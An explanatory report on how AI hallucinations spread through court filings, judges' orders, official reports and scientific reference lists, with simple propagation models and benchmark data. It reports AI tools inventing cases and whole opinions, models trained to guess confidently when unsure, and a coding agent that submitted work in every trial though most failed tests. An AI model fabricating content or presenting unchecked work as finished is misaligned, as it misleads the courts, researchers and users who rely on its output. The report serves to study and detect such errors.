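# How AI errors spread unnoticed through documents, code, data and automated work

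## What it means for an AI error to spread silently

AI systems sometimes produce false statements that look just like true ones. When nobody notices one, other people and programs build on it, and it ends up in work its original author never touched. This has happened in court rulings, scientific papers, software and datasets.

A Georgia divorce case shows how short this process can be. The husband's lawyer filed a response citing two court decisions that do not exist, and the trial judge's order then relied on the same two decisions, according to Watkins (2025), writing for the state's Court of Appeals in *Shahid v. Esaam*. The lawyer appears to have drafted the order too. Judges in many state courts rely on lawyers to prepare orders, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog.

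The response and the order are both artifacts, products of work that others may reuse, such as papers, programs, datasets and summaries. The response is upstream, where the error starts, and the order is downstream, because somebody built it from the response. The appeals court suspected generative AI but made no finding on who or what put the cases into the order. If a language model invented them, they are hallucinations, the term for plausible but false content that a language model produces. In other settings, the next user of an artifact may be an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools and its own earlier output. An agent can write a dozen intermediate artifacts and reuse all of them, so the upstream and downstream artifacts may both belong to a single task.

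### Three conditions

An error propagates silently when all of the following hold:

1. The content is wrong.
2. Nothing signals this to whoever reuses it.
3. A later artifact relies on it.

A signal here means a crash, a warning or a visible oddity attached to the faulty content itself. A general notice that AI can make mistakes does not count, because it applies to true and false sentences alike. The possibility of checking does not count either. Anyone could have looked up the two Georgia cases and found nothing, but an invented citation looks like a real one on the page. Finished code has the same problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports on 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every trial and an external test accepted 44% of it, so submission did not indicate whether the work was right.

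A document can repeat an error without relying on it. The Court of Appeals listed the lawyer's invented cases in an appendix to its opinion, but it labeled them fictitious and did not rely on them. A text search would wrongly count these mentions as copies of the error.

On appeal, 11 of the 15 citations in the same lawyer's brief were bogus, and the judges caught them. Those errors took up the time of the court and the other side, but they did not spread, because no ruling relied on them. A tally of fake citations in filings therefore shows how many errors were made, but not how many were reused.

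Two people can also make the same mistake independently, in which case the error has not spread. To show that an error was copied, an investigator needs either a record of the copying or evidence that the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. If two models each guess a stranger's birthday at random and both are wrong, they will give the same date about once in 364 times, so a match on such an arbitrary detail points to copying. A match is weaker evidence when models tend to make the same guesses, as they may if they have learned from similar text and favour the same plausible title or name. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a growing number of non-existent works that already appear on Google Scholar as references in other papers. Its count does not distinguish between references that authors copied and references that models invented more than once.

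The conditions for silent propagation don't mention intent, so they can cover the spread of deliberate disinformation. If somebody plants a falsehood and a later author repeats it in good faith, the later author's artifact meets all the conditions. The planted original is a lie rather than an error. It also calls for different defences, because a liar can study the checks and work around them, whereas hallucinations aren't meant to deceive anyone.

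A statement can also become false after it is written. Watkins cites a 1991 Georgia decision and notes that a 1994 decision overruled it "on other grounds", which means that the point at issue still stands. But a lawyer might copy a citation on the overruled point from an old brief. The claim was correct in 1992 and wrong in 1995, and nothing in the old brief shows the change. It is sensible to judge content when it is reused. By that rule, only the new brief contains an error, and copying the citation counts as silent propagation even though no earlier writer made a mistake.

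### Why language models produce fluent falsehoods

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation covers each main stage of training.

In pretraining, a model learns to imitate the distribution of a very large body of text. Spelling follows patterns, so a well-trained model rarely misspells. Birthdays follow none. A model that met a person's birthday once, or never, has little to go on except what birthdays generally look like. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with an easier task: sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones, from a pool that is half of each. Any language model can double as such a sorter, if one calls a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability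 above a set threshold. They prove that a model that sorts badly must also write badly:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid to erroneous statements. It is small for birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The term δ measures how much the model's probabilities differ from those in the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. For facts without a pattern, this leads to a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

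This does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs. The two claims probably conflict less than they seem to, because the proof counts any mismatch between the model's output and the correct answer as hallucination, which would presumably include a refusal. Confident wrong answers, which mislead people downstream in a way that refusals rarely do, are avoidable in principle.

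These errors persist because of the second stage, post-training, and the tests that guide it. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero, so tuning a model for such scores rewards guessing. The guesses are also specific ("September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn"), which makes them look like knowledge. Human graders, too, often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward models used in training inherit this preference, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Yet *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* points to evidence that models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, so some doubt may exist inside the model without reaching the reader.

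### How reliable the best models are now

Penalizing wrong answers gives models a reason to abstain when they are unsure. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for abstaining. A score of zero means the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones, so guessing raises its expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't get right. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, reported that the lowest rate in November 2025 was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. A year later, on a revised question set, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

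That is a large improvement, but not all leading models share it. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of all questions wrong. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to roughly two in three. The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Carbon is therefore much safer for someone who plans to reuse the answers without checking them, although it answers fewer questions correctly.

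Recall also remains harder than reasoning for the top models, which fits Kalai and colleagues' account of facts that follow no pattern. On HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question expert exam split evenly between reasoning and knowledge, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 78% on the reasoning questions but 58% and 50%, respectively, on the knowledge questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The knowledge questions may simply be harder, so this evidence is only suggestive.

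A model that can answer a question correctly may not do so every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When one success among several tries was enough, they scored 100%, so they had the ability. When they had to be right on repeated tries and across all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models scored 80 percentage points lower on this strict measure than when one success was enough.

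These error rates don't carry over to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had already failed it, which makes the exam harder than a random sample of easy tasks. Also, 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, so the rate for text-only work is likely to differ. The gap between succeeding once and succeeding consistently is the more useful finding, because automated work requires consistent success. Leading models also fall short in other ways on realistic assignments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

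### Two simple models of error

The two simple models below illustrate why small error rates matter in long tasks, and why some errors multiply while others disappear. Their inputs are invented, so the results are not estimates.

Suppose a task has n steps and each goes wrong with probability p, independently of the rest. A single step goes right with probability 1 − p, and all of them go right with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one error is therefore

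1 − (1 − p)^n

If each step of a task has a 2% chance of introducing an error, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one error in 20 steps is about 33%. Over 50 steps it is 64%. To get the 20-step figure down to 5%, the error rate per step would have to fall to about 0.26%.

Errors in real steps are not independent. In the extreme case, every step fails in one run out of 50 and no step fails in the other 49. Each step still fails 2% of the time, but the chance of at least one error in a run is 2% instead of the 33% for independent steps, and the bad run contains 20 errors. Actual work probably falls somewhere between these two cases. Neither case includes the possibility that an early mistake makes later steps more likely to fail, or that a later step repairs an earlier one. The connections between steps also matter. Jarmak contrasts pipelines, where a fault contaminates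 everything downstream, with shared systems that label each piece's origin and state, where a fault can stay local.

That formula covers errors made. For errors reused, let k be the number of later artifacts that draw on a faulty one, u the chance that a reuse includes the faulty part, and d the chance that somebody detects the error before passing it on. On average, one error then produces

R = k·u·(1 − d)

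copies in the next round. Epidemiologists use the same kind of number for infections, and the threshold is the same: above 1 the copies grow in number, below 1 they dwindle.

If k = 4 and u = 0.5, each error would leave two copies without any detection. If d = 0.4, R is 1.2, and the rounds bring 1.2 copies, then 1.44, then 1.73, for a total of about 31 after ten rounds. If d = 0.6, R is 0.8, and the rounds shrink from 0.8 copies to 0.64 to 0.51 and so on, for a total of 0.8/(1 − 0.8), or about four. The threshold is d = 0.5, so a check can stop the spread even if it misses four errors in ten.

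These are averages, and individual errors vary a lot. Even at R = 1.2, if each of the four reuses independently has a 30% chance of carrying the error, about 60% of errors eventually die out by chance. Someone who followed a handful of errors and saw most vanish could easily conclude, wrongly, that the problem resolves itself.

The formula assumes that k, u and d are the same for every artifact and every round, and that each reuser checks independently. These assumptions don't hold well in practice. A few artifacts get reused thousands of times and most hardly at all, so an average k describes neither group. Authors and automated tools routinely build on earlier reference lists, as Zhao and colleagues note, so one unchecked list can pass on several errors at once. Errors can also become harder to detect as copies accumulate. A checker who finds a non-existent paper listed in Google Scholar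 may take the listing as proof that the paper exists. This is a form of false corroboration, which means mistaking copies of one error for independent evidence that it is true.

Measured detection rates can be low. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 biology preprints containing references that matched no known work, and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published journal version. This is a survival rate, the share of errors still present after a given check. If d were about 0.15, as this figure suggests, R would exceed 1 once k·u passed roughly 1.2. The comparison is loose because the figure describes errors that stayed in one paper as it moved to a journal, not errors that spread to other people's papers.

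The assumption most likely to mislead is that every error is equally easy to catch. Suppose every reader spots the same 60% of errors and no reader ever spots the other 40%, so that d averages 0.6. With k = 4 and u = 0.5, the first round still averages 0.8 copies per error, which looks like decline. But all of those copies are of errors that nobody spots, for which R is 2, so their number doubles every round from then on. An average detection rate is therefore a poor guide to spread unless it is broken down by how hard each type of error is to check.

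## From court filings into court orders and official reports

Judges have signed orders that rest on decisions no court ever issued. Made-up cases should be among the easier errors to catch, because real decisions have a volume and page number that a reader can look up in a minute or two. Once an order is signed, the error is harder to remove, because the order binds the parties until a judge sets it aside, and later readers tend to assume that the court checked its sources.

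### What the public count includes

The problem became famous through *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. The passenger's lawyers did their research with ChatGPT and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such incidents. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. The fakes wasted a good deal of time, but no judge relied on them in a ruling.

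Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025. By 23 November 2026 he had found 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). An entry is normally a decision in which a court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that somebody relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin also includes a few decisions where people alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it.

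This is mostly a count of errors that somebody caught. If a judge signs an order containing a fake citation and nobody checks the citation, the order won't be in the database. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the count either, because the number of filings drafted with AI is unknown. Charlotin told Robert he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". That is a fair reading of the known cases, but it doesn't account for fakes that went unnoticed.

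The quarterly numbers fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools, but part of it may be due to cases being added late. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reported that the database held 2,184 cases on 10 October, and it grew by 150 in the following six weeks or so. Only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so if the figures are directly comparable, at least 33 of the additions date from earlier quarters, and those quarters' totals are still rising.

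### Orders that one side writes

Many state judges have one side's lawyer draft orders, which they then sign with or without changes. This saves the judges time, but the ruling can come from the same office as the brief and contain the same mistakes. The judge may be the only person left who could stop a fake citation from becoming part of the ruling.

In the Georgia divorce case described earlier, the wife wanted to reopen the divorce, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before giving notice of the suit by publication. Watkins recounts that the response from the husband's lawyer cited five cases that do not appear to exist, besides the two fictitious cases that reached the trial court's order.

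On appeal, the husband argued that the judges could not review the findings because the wife had not supplied a transcript of the hearing. This argument is normally strong because appeals courts presume that trial judges followed the law, and without a transcript the losing side usually has nothing to rebut that presumption with. A claim is therefore harder to challenge once it moves from a lawyer's brief into a ruling. The wife overcame the presumption because neither case cited in the order existed, so the error was visible in the order itself. The appeals court vacated the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. She would probably have had a harder time if the order had misrepresented real cases.

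When the decision came out, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* estimated that American courts had received hundreds of filings with hallucinated citations. Its author had never seen a court point out a hallucinated citation in a judge's order.

Less than a year later, the Georgia Supreme Court faced a much more serious example. Hannah Payne, who is serving life in prison plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, had asked for a new trial. The prosecutor used AI to draft the briefs opposing her request and the proposed order denying it. She later acknowledged to the court that she had not independently verified the citations in either. The trial judge denied the request in September 2025. In its opinion, *Payne v. State* (Land, 2026), the Supreme Court identified nine citations in the order to cases that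 either do not exist or do not support the point. The prosecutor then identified twelve more problem cases in her trial court briefs.

At the Supreme Court hearing, the prosecutor said that the order had been revised after she drafted it. Law&Crime's *Citations to cases that don't exist* compared the two versions. The proposed order was 37 pages long and the signed one 33, but both contained the same number of citations, so any editing seems to have left the citations unchanged.

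The prosecutor, the judge and Payne's own lawyer all missed the fake citations before the Supreme Court raised them in March 2026, six months after the order. Payne's lawyer apologized to the justices and said he sometimes doesn't read all the cases in an opponent's brief. By then the prosecutor had filed another brief, this time in the Supreme Court, and she later withdrew nine of the authorities it cited.

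The same fake citations appeared in the prosecutor's brief and in her proposed order. She may have copied them from one to the other, or the software may have produced them in both. The judge signing the order is a clearer case of reuse, because it made one side's unchecked text the court's own reasons. The record does not show whether the judge would have granted a new trial without the false citations. The Supreme Court vacated the order, left the conviction in place and sent the request back for a fresh decision. It also barred both sides' lawyers from writing the new order.

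In June 2026, in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, Georgia's Court of Appeals again reviewed a trial court order that relied on at least one hallucinated case. The plaintiffs' attorney had drafted the order. Berman, in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, quotes the appeals court as saying that the order also ignored binding Georgia precedent, misquoted cases and confused constitutional claims with employment discrimination. These other faults make it hard to say how much the invented case affected the result. They also suggest that the trial judge had not read the draft closely, since a judge who knew the subject could have noticed several of them without looking up a citation.

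Errors in orders like these probably don't spread far beyond the parties, because a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts and lawyers seldom cite a routine state order in another case. In the simple model of reuse, k is small. Legal databases may still reproduce the text, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how these databases represent authorities that do not exist.

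### From a Reddit article to a signed order

A California dispute over a dog named Kyra has left an unusually complete trail. The California Court of Appeal's *Torres Campos v. Munoz* (2026) allows a reader to follow a fake citation from document to document:

1. An article on Reddit about pet custody described *Marriage of Twigg* as a "watershed" decision of the California Supreme Court. There is no such case. The volume and page given for it belong to a criminal appeal.
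2. A friend sent the article to Leslie Munoz, whose former partner, Joan Pablo Torres, wanted shared custody of the dog. She cited *Twigg* in a declaration to the family court. Her lawyer, a cousin working for free, cited it in a letter to the other side along with a second false reference, *Marriage of Teegarden*.
3. Munoz won. The court told Torres's lawyer to write up the order, even though Torres had lost, and the draft cited both cases. The court approved it.
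4. Munoz's lawyer cited both cases again on appeal. When Torres finally objected that they were inventions, she called the accusation baseless and supplied a decision date and two further references for *Twigg*. Those were fictitious too.
5. The appeals court asked her for a copy of the decision, and she admitted that it did not exist.

The second false reference shows that people were copying, because the letter, the order and the appeal papers all give the same wrong year, volume and page for *Teegarden*, a real 1986 decision about spousal support. It is less clear where the errors began. Nobody established whether AI wrote the Reddit article. Munoz's lawyer conceded that she may have got some of the false information from AI tools.

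The family court checked the draft order only against its own oral ruling before approving it. That check can show whether the lawyer reported the decision correctly, but not whether the cases cited in support are real.

Munoz's lawyer said she had assumed someone had already vetted the citations because they were in the court's official record. But one of the two documents she named as the source was her own client's declaration, which her side had filed. Daily Journal's *Citation laundering* uses its title as the name for this process, in which each new document makes the fake look more respectable and each reader assumes someone else checked it. The lawyer had an obvious interest in an innocent explanation, so her account may not be the whole truth. But she kept defending *Twigg* after Torres had told the court it was invented, arguing, among other things, that the trial court had cited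 it.

The appeals court agreed that the trial court had erred by relying solely on fictional cases, but it upheld the order. Torres's own lawyer had drafted it and raised no objection at the time, so Torres had forfeited the right to complain. The rule is sensible because it pushes parties to speak up while a mistake is easy to fix and stops them from saving an objection in case they lose. Here, though, it left in force a ruling that rests on two false citations. Whether such a ruling survives can therefore depend on who drafted it. Payne's lawyer had also missed the fake citations, but he had not written the order in that case, and the Georgia court vacated it.

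### Errors that begin in the judge's own office

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors made by their own staff. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. A law school intern had used ChatGPT to research the opinion, against the judge's policy. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had issued a temporary restraining order that referred to parties, allegations and declarations that did not exist. His law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to summarize the case file. Both judges said that drafts normally went through several layers of review in their offices, and that in each case staff had published an early draft by mistake, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*.

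The litigants found the errors in both cases. A lawyer for CorMedix wrote to Neals on 22 July, about three weeks after the opinion. He listed three cases whose outcomes Neals had reported backwards and several quotations that did not appear in the decisions Neals attributed them to. He did not ask Neals to reconsider the ruling. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day and filed a corrected version on 19 August (Konnath, 2025, *NJ Judge Files Corrected Version Of Error-Filled Opinion*).

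ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reports that, within three weeks, lawyers suing a different biopharma company had cited the opinion to their own court as supporting authority. The company's lawyers pointed out some of the errors, and the plaintiffs' lawyers said they would withdraw the citation. The errors seem to have stopped spreading there, before a second judge relied on the opinion, but they had already gone from an intern's research to a federal opinion to a filing in an unrelated case. The lawyers who made that filing had a better excuse than most, because a judge really had issued the opinion they cited. Looking it up would have confirmed that it existed, but they would have had to check its sources to find the problem.

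It is hard to say how common this is. The office that administers the federal courts told the Senate that it does not systematically track such incidents nationally, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations*.

### Whether the other side catches the errors

Lawyers do not always catch fake cases, even though their job is to attack each other's arguments. CorMedix's lawyer caught them, but Payne's lawyer did not, despite having a client with far more at stake.

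An error can still end up in a court ruling after someone has caught it. In a California case about a protective order for a child, the father's lawyer filed a closing brief that cited a nonexistent decision and misstated the legal definition of abuse. The mother's lawyer pointed out both problems before the judge ruled. The judge's ruling still repeated the passage word for word, including a missing space after a section sign, except that it changed the mother's first name to "Mother". The California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026) treats the missing space as a sign that the judge may have copied and pasted from the brief. The opinion does not explain where the fake case came from, so AI may not have been responsible. The appeals court reversed the ruling in May 2026, about 17 months after the tentative decision to refuse the order, and assigned the case to a different judge.

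The misstatement of the law probably did more damage than the fake case. The statute lists four separate kinds of abuse, but the judge wrote as if a fear of imminent serious injury were always required.

A contract dispute between a lawyer and the City of Aberdeen, Mississippi, is even stronger evidence against the idea that opponents will catch these errors. Both sides filed fake citations, six in total across three documents, and the court discovered them when it tried to look up the cases. All four lawyers learned from the judge's December 2025 order that their own filings contained hallucinations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*. The plaintiff's lawyer had answered a motion containing one invented case, apparently without noticing it, and the answering brief contained two more.

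Both sides had a motive to check each other's citations. They were already fighting over legal fees that the judge had ordered the city's lawyers to pay, and finding a fake citation would have helped either side's case. Each filing also carried the signatures of two lawyers, an out-of-state attorney who had drafted it and a local one who was supposed to supervise, but the local lawyers had not checked the citations. One of them had let his colleague add his signature to earlier filings that he had not read, and he did not know that these ones were being filed.

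The court in Aberdeen stopped the errors from reaching a ruling because somebody there tried to find the cited cases, which the trial judges in Georgia had failed to do.

People without lawyers are an even weaker point in the system. They account for 885 of the American entries in Charlotin's database, compared with 587 that involve lawyers, by Vaquill's count in October 2026. If the other side has a lawyer, that lawyer can look up the cases. If neither side has one, the job falls to the judge. Cost is less of an obstacle than it used to be. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), published on the nonprofit Free Law Project's site, describes the organization's free tools for checking citations against court records. But people won't think to use these tools unless they know that AI invents cases. The database cannot show how many fake citations go unnoticed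 when neither side has a lawyer, because those cases are the least likely to produce a decision about the problem.

### Who files this material

Among lawyers, small practices dominate the known cases. Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford study, took 114 American cases from Charlotin's database, covering June 2023 to early October 2025. In each, the court or the opposing lawyer had attributed inaccuracies in a lawyer's filing to AI, or suspected it. They involved 129 firms and government offices:

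| Size of practice | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| More than 25 lawyers | 11 | 8.5% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

The plaintiff's side was responsible in 56% of the cases and the defendant's in 31%. The rest were matters such as bankruptcy and probate, where those labels don't fit well.

Pfefferkorn concludes that the typical offender is a small practice using ChatGPT for a plaintiff. That describes the sample well, but it doesn't show that small firms make this mistake more often than large ones, because it doesn't account for the share of all court filings that small firms produce. Large firms may also get fakes from the models just as often but have staff who catch them before filing.

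Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the AI tool used. Of those, 18 involved ChatGPT and six involved AI tools from Westlaw, a research service that lawyers pay for, so buying a specialist product does not guarantee accuracy. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that retrieve documents before answering, though newer versions may do better.

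Pfefferkorn's sample included no prosecutors, but Payne's case a few months later shows how quickly such a profile can go out of date. The share of cases involving people who represented themselves has hardly changed, however. Pfefferkorn found 160 such cases in America, alongside the 114 involving lawyers, so the share was 58%. In Vaquill's figures a year later, it was 60%.

### The size of sanctions

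Most of the fines are modest. Vaquill found dollar figures for 158 of the American entries involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000. The largest was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. These figures mix fines with awards of the other side's legal fees, so they overstate the punishment in some cases. The lawyer in the Georgia divorce case had to pay $2,500, the most the law allowed.

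Courts can impose harsher penalties on lawyers than fines. In the Aberdeen case, Judge Sharion Aycock fined the two lawyers who drafted the filings $2,500 and $3,500, removed them from the case and barred them from her court's district for two years. She also removed the local lawyers, who each paid $1,000. Their clients had to find new lawyers, and the trial planned for March 2026 did not take place. The previous December, she had ordered another Mississippi lawyer to pay more than $20,000 in sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025). The Georgia Supreme Court did not fine the prosecutor in Payne's case, but it suspended her from practicing before it for six months and required 12 extra hours of training.

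Lawyers who admit their mistakes tend to fare better. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court imposed a $2,500 sanction and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. In *Mata*, too, Castel punished the lawyers largely for standing by the fakes after others had questioned them. This incentive helps stop errors from spreading, because a lawyer who corrects a brief before the judge rules removes the fake while it is still in only one document.

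There is less evidence that sanctions prevent the mistake. One of the Aberdeen lawyers apologized to the court in January 2026, then filed two more documents with hallucinated material in a bankruptcy case that March. She was not fined in the Aberdeen case until June, so this shows only that a public hearing and the threat of punishment failed to change her habits. Five lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared in more than one case, one of them in four within 30 days. These are only a few people, and the database does not count mistakes avoided by lawyers who were scared into checking their citations. Still, Charlotin attributes the recent decline mostly to better software rather than more careful lawyers.

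Even after a court punishes the lawyer, vacating or correcting the ruling takes a separate decision. In California's dog case, the appeals court sanctioned Munoz's lawyer for citing the fictitious cases but left standing the order that relied on them.

### Reports outside the courts

Government and consultancy reports have no opposing side with a right to reply, and readers may trust them in a similar way. In May 2025 the news site NOTUS found that the US government's report on children's health, *Make Our Children Healthy Again*, cited studies that did not exist. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected version. Later that year Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government on the penalty system for welfare recipients, after an academic found invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment in it. In June 2026,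 *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026) described hallucinations in a report on AI by KPMG, another large consultancy.

The Australian department said that the corrections left the report's recommendations unchanged. That is reassuring only if the recommendations had other support, since they may never have depended on the sources. One of the Aberdeen lawyers similarly argued that her statements of the law were right even though the cases were fake. The judge gave her no credit for this and, quoting another court, called it a "stroke of pure luck".

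Nobody appears to have traced a later decision to the invented material in any of these three reports, but that is only weak evidence that no such decision exists. Judges have to give written reasons and the losing side can appeal, which is how the chains in Georgia and California came to light. But a ministry or company that acts on a report rarely publishes which footnotes it relied on.

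## Invented references that pass peer review

Fabricated references, which cite works that do not exist, are easier to count in scientific papers than in court filings because researchers can download millions of papers and look up the works they cite. Several teams published counts in 2026. They agree that many fabricated references get past peer review and that the number has risen quickly since 2024, but their estimates of the total differ widely.

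### References that match nothing

Zhao and colleagues made the largest count, released in May 2026. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four places. Three of these host preprints, which are papers that authors post without peer review: arXiv for mathematics, physics and computer science, bioRxiv for biology, and SSRN for the social sciences, law and the humanities. The fourth, PubMed Central, is an archive of published biomedical papers, from which they took a random 10% of recent ones. They then narrowed the references down:

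1. They searched for each title in an index built from two large databases of academic work, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to find and remove references to things other than academic works. That left 2.33% without a match.
3. They extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search, which reduced the share to 1.54%.
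4. They looked up the rest on Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if the search returned a clear match, or if several papers cited a work with the same title.

A real reference can fail all of these checks. Some works are too obscure to be in the databases, and formatting problems prevent other titles from matching. Papers from before ChatGPT also had unmatched references, at a fairly steady rate until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treat that rate as the baseline and count only the excess as hallucinated.

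By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, or about 12,700 fabricated references in one month. Assuming the trend continued to December, Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 for all of 2025. Because this is an extrapolation, it is best read as roughly 150,000.

The method can't identify which references are fake. Suppose 1% of references matched nothing before language models and 1.4% match nothing now. Out of 100,000 references today, 1,400 would have no match, and about 1,000 of those would have gone unmatched anyway. The other 400 are probably fabricated, but an unmatched reference picked at random has only a 29% chance of being one of them (400/1,400). An editor who rejected papers because of an unmatched reference would be wrong more often than right. To study who cites fakes, Zhao and colleagues therefore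 give all unmatched references from the same period the same probability of being hallucinated.

For *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) ran software over 17,842 papers from the ACL, NAACL and EMNLP computational linguistics conferences. It flagged 2,950 papers with at least one doubtful reference. They checked these by hand and found fake references in only 295. Fakes appeared in 5% of papers with one doubtful reference, 61% of those with four, and all ten of those with nine or more.

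Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high or too low, because it assumes that the noise would have stayed level without language models. If real works became harder to match for some other reason, the excess would include some of them. This is less of a worry because, on arXiv, subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44).

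The Google Scholar rule in the last step has the opposite effect. If several papers cite the same fabricated work, the search can show its title with several citations, and the reference then counts as real. The estimate may therefore leave out the fakes that have spread furthest.

### One or two fakes among many real references

Zhao and colleagues found that the fakes were mostly spread thinly across many papers, not concentrated in a small number as they would be if a few dishonest authors were responsible. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of the references match nothing rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which half or more match nothing rose by only 0.1 points. The pattern was similar in PubMed Central (1.4 points against 0.02), though SSRN also had a sizeable group of heavily affected papers (7.4 against 2.0).

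Spot checks can easily miss a fabricated reference when the rest are real. If a paper has 40 references and one is fabricated, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a one-in-eight chance of finding it.

Papers with invented references tend to have less experienced authors. On arXiv, their last authors had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than the last authors on comparable papers, and in PubMed Central 27% fewer. Newcomers probably know the literature less well, so they are less likely to question a plausible title. Solo authors and small teams also cite more invented references than large teams. By 2025, the people most likely to introduce these errors were publishing about as much as everybody else.

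### How many survive screening

ArXiv's moderators, with help from automated tools, screen submissions before they appear. Zhao and colleagues found that 30,981 manuscripts the moderators rejected had hallucinated references at 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones. Even so, they estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations get through. ArXiv doesn't ask its moderators to audit reference lists, so this isn't really a failure of moderation. The moderators seem to reject many of these manuscripts for other faults.

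As mentioned earlier, 85.3% of the fake references in bioRxiv preprints survived into the published versions. That figure covers only preprints that a journal eventually published, so it doesn't count fakes that journals stopped by rejecting the paper, and there may be many of those. Joe Shockman, who runs the reference-checking company Grounded AI, says its software flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in publications. Both findings can be true if journals reject many papers that contain fakes but seldom remove the fakes from papers they accept. A rejected paper can also go to another journal, so its fakes may still be published.

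A journal's influence is a useful guide to its rate of hallucinated references only at the extremes. In PubMed Central, these references were clearly less common in the most influential tenth of journals and clearly more common in the least influential tenth. Among the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent trend.

### Two counts that give different answers

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit of biomedical papers in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, describes their method in *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). The team compared each reference's title and other details, as given in the paper, with the database record for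 its identification number. If these disagreed and further filters did not account for the mismatch, they searched four databases for the title. They called a reference fabricated only if they found the title in none of the four.

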